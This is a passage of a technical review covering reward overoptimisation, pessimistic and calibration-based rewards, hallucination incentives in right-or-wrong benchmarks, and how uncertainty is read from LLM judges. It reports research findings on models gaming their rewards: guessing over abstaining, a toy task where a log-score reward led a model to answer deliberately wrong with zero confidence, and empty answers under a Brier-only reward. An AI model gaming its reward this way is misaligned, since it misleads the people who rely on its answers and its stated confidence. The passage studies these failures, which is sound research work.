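The first rule penalises the largest probability, whichever response it belongs to, and splits the probability evenly between the first two responses. The second rule, the regret rule, gives 75 per cent to the first response and 25 per cent to the second. If the scores are correct, the average reward is 2.5 under the first rule and 2.75 under the regret rule. The paper proves that the regret rule does at least as well as the first whenever the scores rank the responses correctly. If the scores rank the first two responses in the wrong order, the even split does better.

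The experiment trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters against a small proxy reward model and evaluated it with a larger "gold" reward model. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached during training, as an improvement over the initial model and averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
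| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble, penalised for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Wang and colleagues found that both ensembles and the worst-case reward reached lower peak scores than plain PPO. Their results seem to contradict those of Coste and colleagues, who compared final scores after a fixed amount of optimisation. By that point, optimising against a single reward model had often taken the policy past its peak. A developer who can measure true quality during training has less need for pessimism, because they can stop at the peak. Without that measurement, a developer may accept a lower peak in return for a smaller decline.

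The regret method was also tuned with information that might not be available in practice. Wang and colleagues used the gold model to set the initial error budget and tune other settings, though they gave the worst-case reward method the same budget. If human raters replaced the gold model, this step would require new ratings of the policy's responses.

### Results with language models as judges

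A larger reward model may make the same errors as the proxy, especially if both were trained on similar data. Two other studies from 2026 used language models to compare the trained policies' responses. This test is more independent, but it still does not measure what people would prefer.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to DPO. The method splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one policy on each. To generate a response, it takes the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to each possible next token and rescales the results to sum to 1. A response is then likely only if all the policies support it. Training on separate data makes the policies' errors less alike, which partly answers the objection about shared mistakes, but all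 the policies still start from the same language model.

On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an automated judge, ordinary DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell. The ensemble's win rate rose and then levelled off. It peaked at 76.1 per cent with a Llama model, compared with 70.7 and 69.7 per cent for two other methods designed to prevent overoptimisation. With a Mistral model it peaked at 87.2 per cent, compared with 82.8 and 72.4 per cent.

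Two or three members were enough, and adding more to the 7-billion-parameter models made the results worse because each member had less data. Generating text also requires running every member, and the method does not produce a single model that a developer could train further. Barla and colleagues therefore think it suits the last step of a pipeline.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward with the probability that one response beats another. Its method looks for a policy with the highest worst-case win rate across all opponents and all sets of preferences within a chosen distance of the estimated ones. This matters most when a narrow majority decides which response ranks first, because a small error in a 52 per cent preference could reverse the order.

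In simulated games with three responses per prompt, the robust policy had a better worst case than an otherwise similar non-robust policy on all 60 prompts when preferences could shift as far as its training allowed for. But a policy trained for a shift of 0.4 did worse than the non-robust policy on every prompt when preferences could shift by only 0.05.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write summaries. Three language models from other developers, none of them used in training, served as judges and compared the results on 1,000 prompts. Across the six combinations of two training distances and three judges, the robust policy won between 58 and 73 per cent of comparisons in five and 49 per cent in the other. The smaller distance worked better for one judge and the larger for the other two, so the right amount of caution depended on whose preferences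 the policy had to satisfy.

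## Right-or-wrong rewards and the model's own confidence

For mathematics, code and questions of fact, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic checker. The checker compares the policy's answer with a known solution and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), avoids much of the estimation error that a pessimistic reward guards against. But the reward doesn't depend on the model's own uncertainty, so a lucky guess gets 1, the same as a well-supported answer, and "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer.

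### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday gains about 1/365 of a point on average by naming a date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this argument to benchmarks that grade answers as right or wrong. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes. The best response is the most probable answer, whether its chance of being right is 90 per cent or 2 per cent.

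Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it is worth giving. An answer with a 70 per cent chance earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

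Benchmark grading matters even when nobody trains on the benchmark, because developers use the scores to choose between models and methods. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how this can favour the less reliable model. They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the instructions said that errors would not be penalised, GPT-5-mini guessed too and came out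 slightly ahead, with 21.8 per cent right against o4-mini's 20.2.

The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions offered half credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard improved all four models' scores.

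Telling the models the stakes did not make them good judges of what they knew. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

Pretraining also contributes to false answers. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to abstain instead, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this.

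### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, designed its AA-Omniscience benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics to penalise guessing. Its main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise refusals, which corresponds to a threshold of 50 per cent in the formula above. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50 per cent, although only 20 per cent of its responses are wrong.

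The index runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the highest score, 44, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high effort, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Even a leading model can guess often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

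A low rate does not mean that a model knows a lot. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, while Artificial Analysis found the highest accuracy, 67 per cent, in Claude Fable 5.1. These figures also do not show that training rewards explain the differences between developers, because their models differ in data, size, reasoning effort and much else.

### Rewarding an honest confidence

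A penalty for errors teaches a model whether to answer, but not how confident to be in the answers it gives. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead ask the model to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

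If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Its slope with respect to q is 2(p − q), so raising the stated confidence helps while q is below p and hurts once q is above p. The best stated confidence is therefore p.

When q equals p, the expected reward is p². This increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. RLCR thus leaves the choice of answer unchanged and adds a measure of how likely that answer is to be correct.

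Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one of the two essential paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third. They trained other copies of the model on mathematics. The table shows each model's accuracy, followed by its expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy).

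| Trained on | Tested on | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

RLCR changed accuracy little, and it greatly improved calibration on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks it roughly halved the calibration error, but the remaining error, 0.21 or 0.25, is still large. Training on correctness alone made calibration on unfamiliar datasets worse than in the original model, whose error was 0.40 on the six datasets and 0.45 on the five.

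The model trained on correctness gave a confidence of 90 to 100 per cent for almost every HotpotQA answer. A model that always gave 100 per cent and was right 63 per cent of the time would have a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.37. RLCR reduced the Brier score to 0.21. But a model with RLCR's accuracy could reach 0.24 by giving 62 per cent every time, so most of this improvement requires only an average confidence that matches the model's accuracy.

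The rest comes from telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the RLCR model gives the right one higher confidence 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent, or chance, for the correctness-trained model. After training, when the RLCR model answered each question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence gave better accuracy than a plain majority vote.

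Damani and colleagues also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, close to RLCR's, but it did worse on unfamiliar datasets and requires running two models. They trained another model with a reward of half a point for abstaining. When they then made it answer every HotpotQA question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. A reward with one threshold trains a model to judge whether its confidence is above or below that threshold, but teaches it little about how far above or below.

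### How a log score can reward wrong answers

The Brier score is not the only rule under which honesty is the best policy. The logarithmic score adds log q to the reward when the answer is right and log(1 − q) when it is wrong, and it too is best when q equals p. The expected reward for an honest model is then

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is −0.31 when p is 25 per cent and −0.19 when p is 50 per cent, and it stays negative until p reaches about 65 per cent. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving one than by making an honest attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success.

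A larger bonus for right answers doesn't fully solve this. For an honest model, the slope of the expected reward with respect to p is the bonus minus log((1 − p)/p), and that logarithm grows without limit as p approaches zero. So for any bonus, when p is small enough, a less likely answer has a higher expected reward. With the Brier score, the corresponding term is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is always enough.

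Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a toy task. The model saw zero to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes of unknown probability, and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and report zero confidence. After training with the log score, it answered −1 almost every time, with an accuracy of 0 and perfect calibration. After training with the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4 per cent and its calibration error was 0.02.

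The task made this failure unusually likely, because most predictions were uncertain and the prompt suggested −1. Training with the log score on HotpotQA caused no such collapse, and accuracy was 59.5 per cent. The Brier score also led to a failure when the researchers removed the correctness term and trained whole responses on the Brier score alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

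### Repeating the test on other models

RLCR's benefit to calibration has held up in later tests, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics and compared RLCR with their own extension of it, published in October 2026. Their method asks for two confidences, c in the answer and s in the reasoning behind it, and subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

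- a · (c − s)² if the answer is right
- b · s² if the answer is wrong

The weights a and b set the strength of each penalty. The idea is that a model should not have high confidence in an answer if it has low confidence in the reasoning that produced it. The table again gives accuracy, then calibration error.

| Model | Tested on | Correctness reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
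| Qwen2.5-7B | Other tasks | 47.6%, 0.50 | 46.0%, 0.20 | 47.3%, 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other tasks | 47.2%, 0.48 | 51.0%, 0.22 | 51.6%, 0.17 |
| Llama-8B | Mathematics | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |
| Llama-8B | Other tasks | 40.5%, 0.53 | 42.1%, 0.28 | 43.3%, 0.19 |

RLCR improved calibration in all six comparisons. On mathematics it also lowered accuracy for all three models, by 0.6 to 7.4 percentage points, whereas Damani and colleagues had found a loss of only 0.2 points. In a closer replication of the original experiment, with training on HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.43 to 0.07 and accuracy fell from 56.3 to 54.7 per cent.

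RL-ARC recovered some or most of the lost accuracy and had the lowest calibration error throughout. However, its reward no longer favours honesty, because the model scores best by understating its chance of being right when both weights are above zero. With both weights at 1, for example, the best stated confidence for an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right is about 48 per cent. Smaller weights reduce this bias.

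Lowering an overconfident model's confidence on every answer can improve its calibration without making its confidence a better guide to which answers are wrong. On unfamiliar tasks, RL-ARC was no better than RLCR at ranking right answers above wrong ones for the Qwen2.5 and Llama models, and only slightly better for Qwen3. Much of its calibration advantage on these tasks may therefore come from generally lower confidence.

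### When repeated answers stop varying

We can measure a model's uncertainty without having it state a confidence by asking the same question several times and seeing how much the answers differ, as in the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested. This method works only if the model's answers vary when it is unsure, and alignment training can remove that variation.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For 40 per cent of the questions, all ten answers from an aligned model fell into a single group when Liu compared their wording. Grouping them by numerical representations of their meaning raised the figure to 79 per cent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. The wording-based figure was still 38 per cent at a temperature of 1.5, which makes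 sampling more random than the usual setting of 1 by giving unlikely words a higher probability.

If all ten answers to a question agree, an uncertainty estimate based on their differences is zero whether the shared answer is right or wrong, so it cannot separate correct answers from errors on such questions. A developer who took agreement for confidence would count a misconception that the model always repeats among its most reliable answers.

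The evidence suggests that preference training, and DPO in particular, is responsible for the loss. In one model family that Liu followed through training, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group rose from 0 per cent after pretraining to 1.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and 4.0 per cent after DPO. But DPO does not always have this effect, since another family, Tulu 3, reached only 0.5 per cent after DPO and right-or-wrong rewards. The largest change was in Qwen3-14B, from 1.0 per cent in the pretrained model to 28.5 per cent in the aligned one, but that comparison covers all the training after pretraining, so it cannot show which stage caused the loss.

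Earlier theory had explained why preference training might reduce variety. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and 60 per cent of raters prefer one of them. A perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model gives the preferred response a reward 0.41 higher than the other. With the KL coefficient β at 1, the best policy gives the preferred response 60 per cent of the probability, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, that rises to 98 per cent, and the minority's choice almost disappears. Theorists called this preference collapse. The KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent it, because it pulls the policy towards the reference model rather than the raters' split. If the reference model already gave the preferred response 90 per cent, the best policy would give it 93 per cent even with β at 1.

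Researchers first treated the loss of variety mainly as a problem for creative writing and style. Token entropy can partly substitute for that variety in uncertainty estimates. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or parts of words) as it writes a single answer. In the model family that Liu followed, token entropy after DPO was 66 per cent of its original value. On the TruthfulQA questions with only one group of answers, it separated right from wrong answers slightly better than chance, scoring 0.60 (chance is 0.5). Over all the TruthfulQA questions, it scored only 0.52.

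It worked better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 0.72. Keeping only the least uncertain half of the answers raised accuracy from 84.4 to 93.2 per cent.

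## Reading one verdict from an LLM judge

An LLM judge's uncertainty shows up in the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens and in how much its verdict changes when it judges the same response again. Evaluators usually record neither. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (November 2026), a study of numerical rating scales, follows common practice by setting every judge's temperature to 0, so that the judge always writes its most probable next token, and recording one number per response.

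### From token probabilities to a score

Suppose a prompt asks a judge to rate a response from 1 to 9. When the judge reaches the score, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An evaluator can rescale the probabilities of the nine allowed digits to sum to 1, which gives a distribution over scores. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) outputs the most probable digit, which is the mode of this distribution, and discards the rest.

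The same calculation works for a yes-or-no verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) defines the probability of a yes as

P(yes) = q(yes tokens)/(q(yes tokens) + q(no tokens))

where q is the total probability of all the tokens that express that verdict. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.5, "YES" has 0.2 and "No" has 0.2, then P(yes) is 0.7/0.9, or 78 per cent. The written verdict is just "yes". Ranking responses by written verdicts produces so many ties that *Auditing the Judge* leaves them out of its main comparisons.

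Some commercial services show only the 20 most probable tokens. That is normally enough for a yes or no, but it cannot cover every score on a 100-point scale.

The choice of reading can change which response wins. Suppose a judge gives two responses these distributions:

| Response | Score distribution | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 (60%), 3 (40%) | 7 | 5.4 |
| B | 6 (90%), 5 (10%) | 6 | 5.9 |

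A has the higher mode and median, but B has the higher mean. The mode does not reflect the 40 per cent chance that A deserves a 3. A score drawn at random from A's distribution beats one drawn from B's 60 per cent of the time. The choice therefore depends on whether we want the response that would usually score higher, which is A, or the one with the higher expected score, which is B. Comparing means also requires treating the steps of the scale as equal, so that the difference between 3 and 5 matters as much as the difference between 5 and 7.

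*TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two responses can have the same most likely score (the mode) but different expected scores (the mean). The mean therefore keeps information that the mode discards, but it still doesn't show how spread out the judge's scores are.

### How much accuracy the mean adds

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two readings, the mode and the mean, using four judges and two benchmarks. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Many of these cases share a judge or a dataset, so they are not independent, but they clearly favour the mean. When GPT-4o scored single responses from RewardBench without reasoning first, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent, which removed a quarter of the errors without another call to the judge.

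Part of the advantage comes from ties. On a scale of whole numbers, two decent responses often have the same most probable score, while their means are almost never equal. Suppose a judge's modes tie on a fifth of pairs and the benchmark gives half credit for a tie. If the means order 70 per cent of those pairs correctly, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, even if the two readings agree on every other pair. An evaluator who sees many ties should therefore check whether the judge finds the responses equal or the scale is too coarse to show a difference.

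The result also holds for some judges that are newer and smaller than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters on scales from 1–3 to 1–100. Ranking responses by the mean matched the human ranking better than ranking them by the mode in most runs where both could be measured. No scale was best overall, and each of the five came first in at least one of the 30 combinations of judge and dataset.

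Liu and colleagues then combined six judges by pooling their distributions before taking a mean. Their method raises each judge's probability for a score to a power that reflects the judge's weight, multiplies the results across judges, and rescales them. This favours scores that the judges agree on, but one judge can nearly rule out a score by giving it a probability close to zero. If one judge splits evenly between 4 and 5 and another gives 1 per cent to 4 and 99 per cent to 5, pooling with equal weights gives about 91 per cent to 5, compared with about 75 per cent for a simple average.

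Pooling all six judges with equal weight gave an average rank correlation with human scores of 0.304 on the original ten test conditions, below the 0.341 of the best single judge in each condition. A small network that learned to weight the judges differently for each response reached 0.383. Its lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant on those ten conditions, but its average lead of 0.039 across 16 conditions was. These comparisons mostly test the effect of the weights, so they don't show how much it helps to pool distributions instead of means.

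### Risk-averse readings

An evaluator may want to mark a response down when the judge gives some probability to a very low score. One way is to subtract the downside deviation, the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean, counting scores above the mean as zero shortfall.

Suppose a response C scores 8 with probability 0.75 and 2 with probability 0.25. Its mean is 6.5, higher than B's 5.9. C's downside deviation is 4.5 × √0.25 = 2.25, so its risk-averse score is 4.25. B's downside deviation is only about 0.28, so its risk-averse score is 5.6, and B ranks above C.

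Wang and colleagues found that risk-averse readings often improved accuracy. This makes sense if a low score in the distribution means the judge detected a possible flaw, such as a factual error that would ruin an otherwise good answer, but less sense if it reflects confusion about the prompt. How much to deduct also depends on the use. A developer screening for dangerous advice has more reason to care about a 25 per cent chance of a 2 than one choosing between two poems.

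### Combining the two presentation orders

A judge's position bias is easiest to see when neither response is better. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured it on 336 pairs of translations that human raters had called ties. They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first and second positions equally often. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first position 385 times and the second 287 times. When the prompt allowed ties, it chose the first 220 times and the second 199 times.

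Evaluators who show a judge two responses in both orders can read a verdict from each order and combine the verdicts, or average the probabilities and then read one verdict. Suppose the judge gives response A a 55 per cent chance of being better when A comes first, and 10 per cent when it comes second. Reading a verdict from each order gives A and B one win each, which looks like a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives A 32.5 per cent, so B wins clearly. The average takes into account that the judge barely preferred A in one order and strongly preferred B in the other.

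Averaging the two distributions and then taking the mean gives the same result as averaging their two means. The order does matter for the mode, the median and most risk-averse readings. Evaluators who use one of these and want to cancel the position effect should normally average the distributions first. If they want to detect the effect, they need to keep the two results separate.

### What reasoning does to the distribution

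Many evaluators ask a judge to reason in writing before it gives a verdict (chain-of-thought prompting). Wang and colleagues found that this narrows the distribution of scores and often lowers accuracy when judges score responses. The exception was pairwise ranking by the smaller judges, where reasoning helped.

The narrowing follows from where the evaluator looks. The full probability of a score is an average over all the reasoning the judge might write:

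P(score) = Σ P(reasoning) · P(score | reasoning)

Once the judge has written an argument, the score is nearly settled, so the last factor is close to 0 or 1. Suppose 60 per cent of a judge's possible arguments for response A end in a 7 and 40 per cent end in a 3. After any one argument, the token probabilities will be concentrated on either 7 or 3, so their mean will be close to one of those scores rather than to 5.4, the average over all the arguments. The uncertainty is mostly about which argument the judge will write, so it can't be measured from a single argument.

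Reasoning can nevertheless make the verdict itself better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as judges, with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. On safety and knowledge it helped little and sometimes hurt. In the cases that Zhang and colleagues read, reasoning was redundant when the better response was obvious, and it hurt when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) is more favourable to reasoning judges in general.

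These results do not contradict the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues recorded only which response the judge chose, so their study compares two point estimates. Reasoning might help a judge check a proof by more than the narrower distribution hurts it, but the loss might outweigh the gain when the judge rates the tone of a letter. For tasks like rating tone, evaluators should first test the mean of the judge's scores without reasoning, which takes little compute.

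### Asking the same judge many times

Evaluators can recover the spread of a reasoning judge's verdicts by running it repeatedly and counting each verdict, even when the service does not reveal token probabilities. They still have to turn the counts into a decision, and a majority vote discards the margin.

Dadkhahi and colleagues asked reasoning judges to choose A, B or a tie, with half the samples in each order. Their method turns the counts into two numbers. The first is the margin,

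s = ½ · log((votes for A + 1)/(votes for B + 1))

and the second rises with the share of ties. A model with three fitted parameters converts these numbers into probabilities for A, B and a tie. The decision rule then minimises the expected absolute error, with B, tie and A coded as −1, 0 and 1. By their formula, this means choosing a winner only if its probability is above 50 per cent and otherwise calling a tie. In other words, the rule reads the median of the calibrated distribution.

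Suppose an LLM judge is sampled 12 times on each of two pairs. The first pair gets five votes for A, four for B and three ties, and the second gets nine for A, none for B and three ties. A majority vote chooses A both times. The margins are 0.09 and 1.15. With illustrative parameters (a weight of 1 on the margin and a fixed weight of 1 for ties), A's probability is 36 per cent for the first pair and 71 per cent for the second, so the rule gives a tie for the first and A for the second.

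The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions matched the reference label, which could be a tie. The first three tasks come from RewardBench 2, and the last uses human ratings of translations.

| Task | Majority, 4 samples | Majority, 12 | Calibrated counts, 4 | Calibrated counts, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
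| Safety | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Chinese–English translation | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |

On the three RewardBench 2 tasks, extra samples made the majority vote slightly worse. This can happen because more samples only make the vote more likely to match the judge's most common verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. The calibrated method improved with more samples, though on most tasks it gained little beyond 12. Two other reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B, showed the same pattern.

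However, the calibrated method also had information that the majority vote lacked. Its parameters were fitted to a labelled sample of 5 per cent of each dataset, usually 50 to 100 examples, which showed how often to expect ties. On factuality, 53 per cent of the reference labels were ties, but the majority vote predicted a tie only about 6 per cent of the time. On the translations, it predicted ties about 49 per cent of the time, when the actual rate was 18 per cent. Some of the calibrated method's gain must therefore come from correcting the tie rate. Comparing it with a majority vote that has a tuned threshold for ties would show how much the rest of the distribution adds.

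On the two tasks for which Dadkhahi and colleagues give figures, 20 labelled examples were enough to beat the majority vote, and the improvement levelled off after about 100. The examples need to come from a similar task, since parameters fitted to translations usually worked poorly on RewardBench 2, and vice versa.

Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared the judge with eight human raters of the Chinese–English translations. They removed one rater at a time and used the majority vote of the others as the reference. The judge matched this reference more often than four of the eight raters did when it used two samples, and more often than seven did when it used 12. The raters matched it only 50 to 61 per cent of the time, so the judge could do better than them without agreeing closely with the reference.

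### The cost of one reading and of many

When the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first, an evaluator can get the whole distribution over verdicts from one short call, or from two if the responses need to be judged in both orders. The judge computes the probabilities whether the evaluator uses the mean or the mode, so using the mean takes no extra calls and there is little reason to discard the probabilities when the service provides them.

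Repeated sampling multiplies the number of tokens a judge generates. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* allows most judges up to 1,024 output tokens and reasoning models between 8,192 and 16,384. Most verdicts will be shorter, but 12 samples at the lower reasoning limit could total about 98,000 tokens for one judgment.

Samples also only estimate a distribution that token probabilities would give exactly. In the first example, responses A and B have mean scores of 5.4 and 5.9. If the evaluator can only sample scores, averaging 12 per response ranks B first about 77 per cent of the time, and averaging 64 does so about 98 per cent of the time. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which evaluates solutions to research-level mathematics, averages 64 independent calls per solution for some of its judges.

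Averaging cannot restore distinctions that a judge rarely makes. In the same paper, two gpt-oss judges used much of the 1-to-10 scale, while two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions scores near 10. Changing the prompt shifted the gpt-oss judges' scores but barely changed the ranking, with correlations above 0.9.

Sampling is therefore easiest to justify when reasoning improves the verdict, the decision is close and a mistake would have serious consequences. An evaluator might also use it only for pairs that a single low-compute reading leaves uncertain, or send those pairs to a stronger judge.

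### Whose uncertainty the spread measures

A judge with a wide distribution could easily have given another verdict, but people would not necessarily disagree about the response. Wang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the spread of a judge's distribution and disagreement among human raters. Their case for using the mean does not depend on a strong correlation, because the mean can predict well which response people prefer without predicting how their votes would split.

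As with soft labels, an LLM judge can predict the majority's answer with high confidence even when the majority is narrow. If 60 per cent of raters would call a post hateful, ten requests for the most likely human label may all return "hateful". Treating that 100 per cent as the share of raters who would say "hateful" overstates it by 40 percentage points.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of sampling with asking a model what proportion of raters would choose a label. They used datasets on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot responses. In 95 per cent of their comparisons, the stated proportions tracked human disagreement better than the frequencies in ten samples did. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label.

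Ni and colleagues also compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, trained with right-or-wrong rewards, with chat models built on the same base models. On items that strongly divided raters, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the chat models in only 18 per cent of comparisons. Prompting the chat models to reason first brought them closer to the human split in 70 per cent, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem. In 40 examples the researchers read where a reasoning model and a chat model differed, the reasoning model usually answered as if everyone would apply the rating guidelines in the same way.

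None of the models did well on the divided items. On each of these items, between a third and a half of the raters were in the minority, so answering "50 per cent" every time would be off by at most 17 percentage points. The language models' stated proportions were off by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the dataset and the type of reasoning. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator should check whether a judge beats this constant answer before using its output to predict disagreement.

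Using several different judges does not remove the problem, because judges can share errors, as the reward models in an ensemble do. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. They had five LLM judges and three people rate 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
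|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, which the study classes as subjective, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. But they agreed with people only 58 and 66 per cent as much as people agreed with each other. On task quality, which has verifiable requirements, the figure was 88 per cent.

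Mukherjee and colleagues measure agreement between two raters by the angle between their score vectors, whose cosine is the correlation. They compared LLM judges and a held-out person with the average of the other two people. On linguistic acceptability, the angles correspond to a correlation of about 0.25 for one judge and 0.38 for the average of five. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of such judges gives about 0.40, still below the held-out person's 0.43. The comparison if anything favours the judges, because averaging removes most of the individual noise from their scores, while the person's scores still contain it. On task quality, the average of two judges was enough to match the person.

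The judges also used a narrower range of scores than people did. This range reflects variation across different answers, which is separate from a judge's uncertainty about one answer. On a second dataset, of health advice, fine-tuning raised three models' spread from 32 per cent of the human level to slightly above it, but their correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. Matching the spread of human scores did not make the judges give high and low scores to the same answers as people did.

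In *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose training a judge directly to match the distribution of human ratings for each response. A judge trained this way also learns any distortions the rating task introduced into those ratings.

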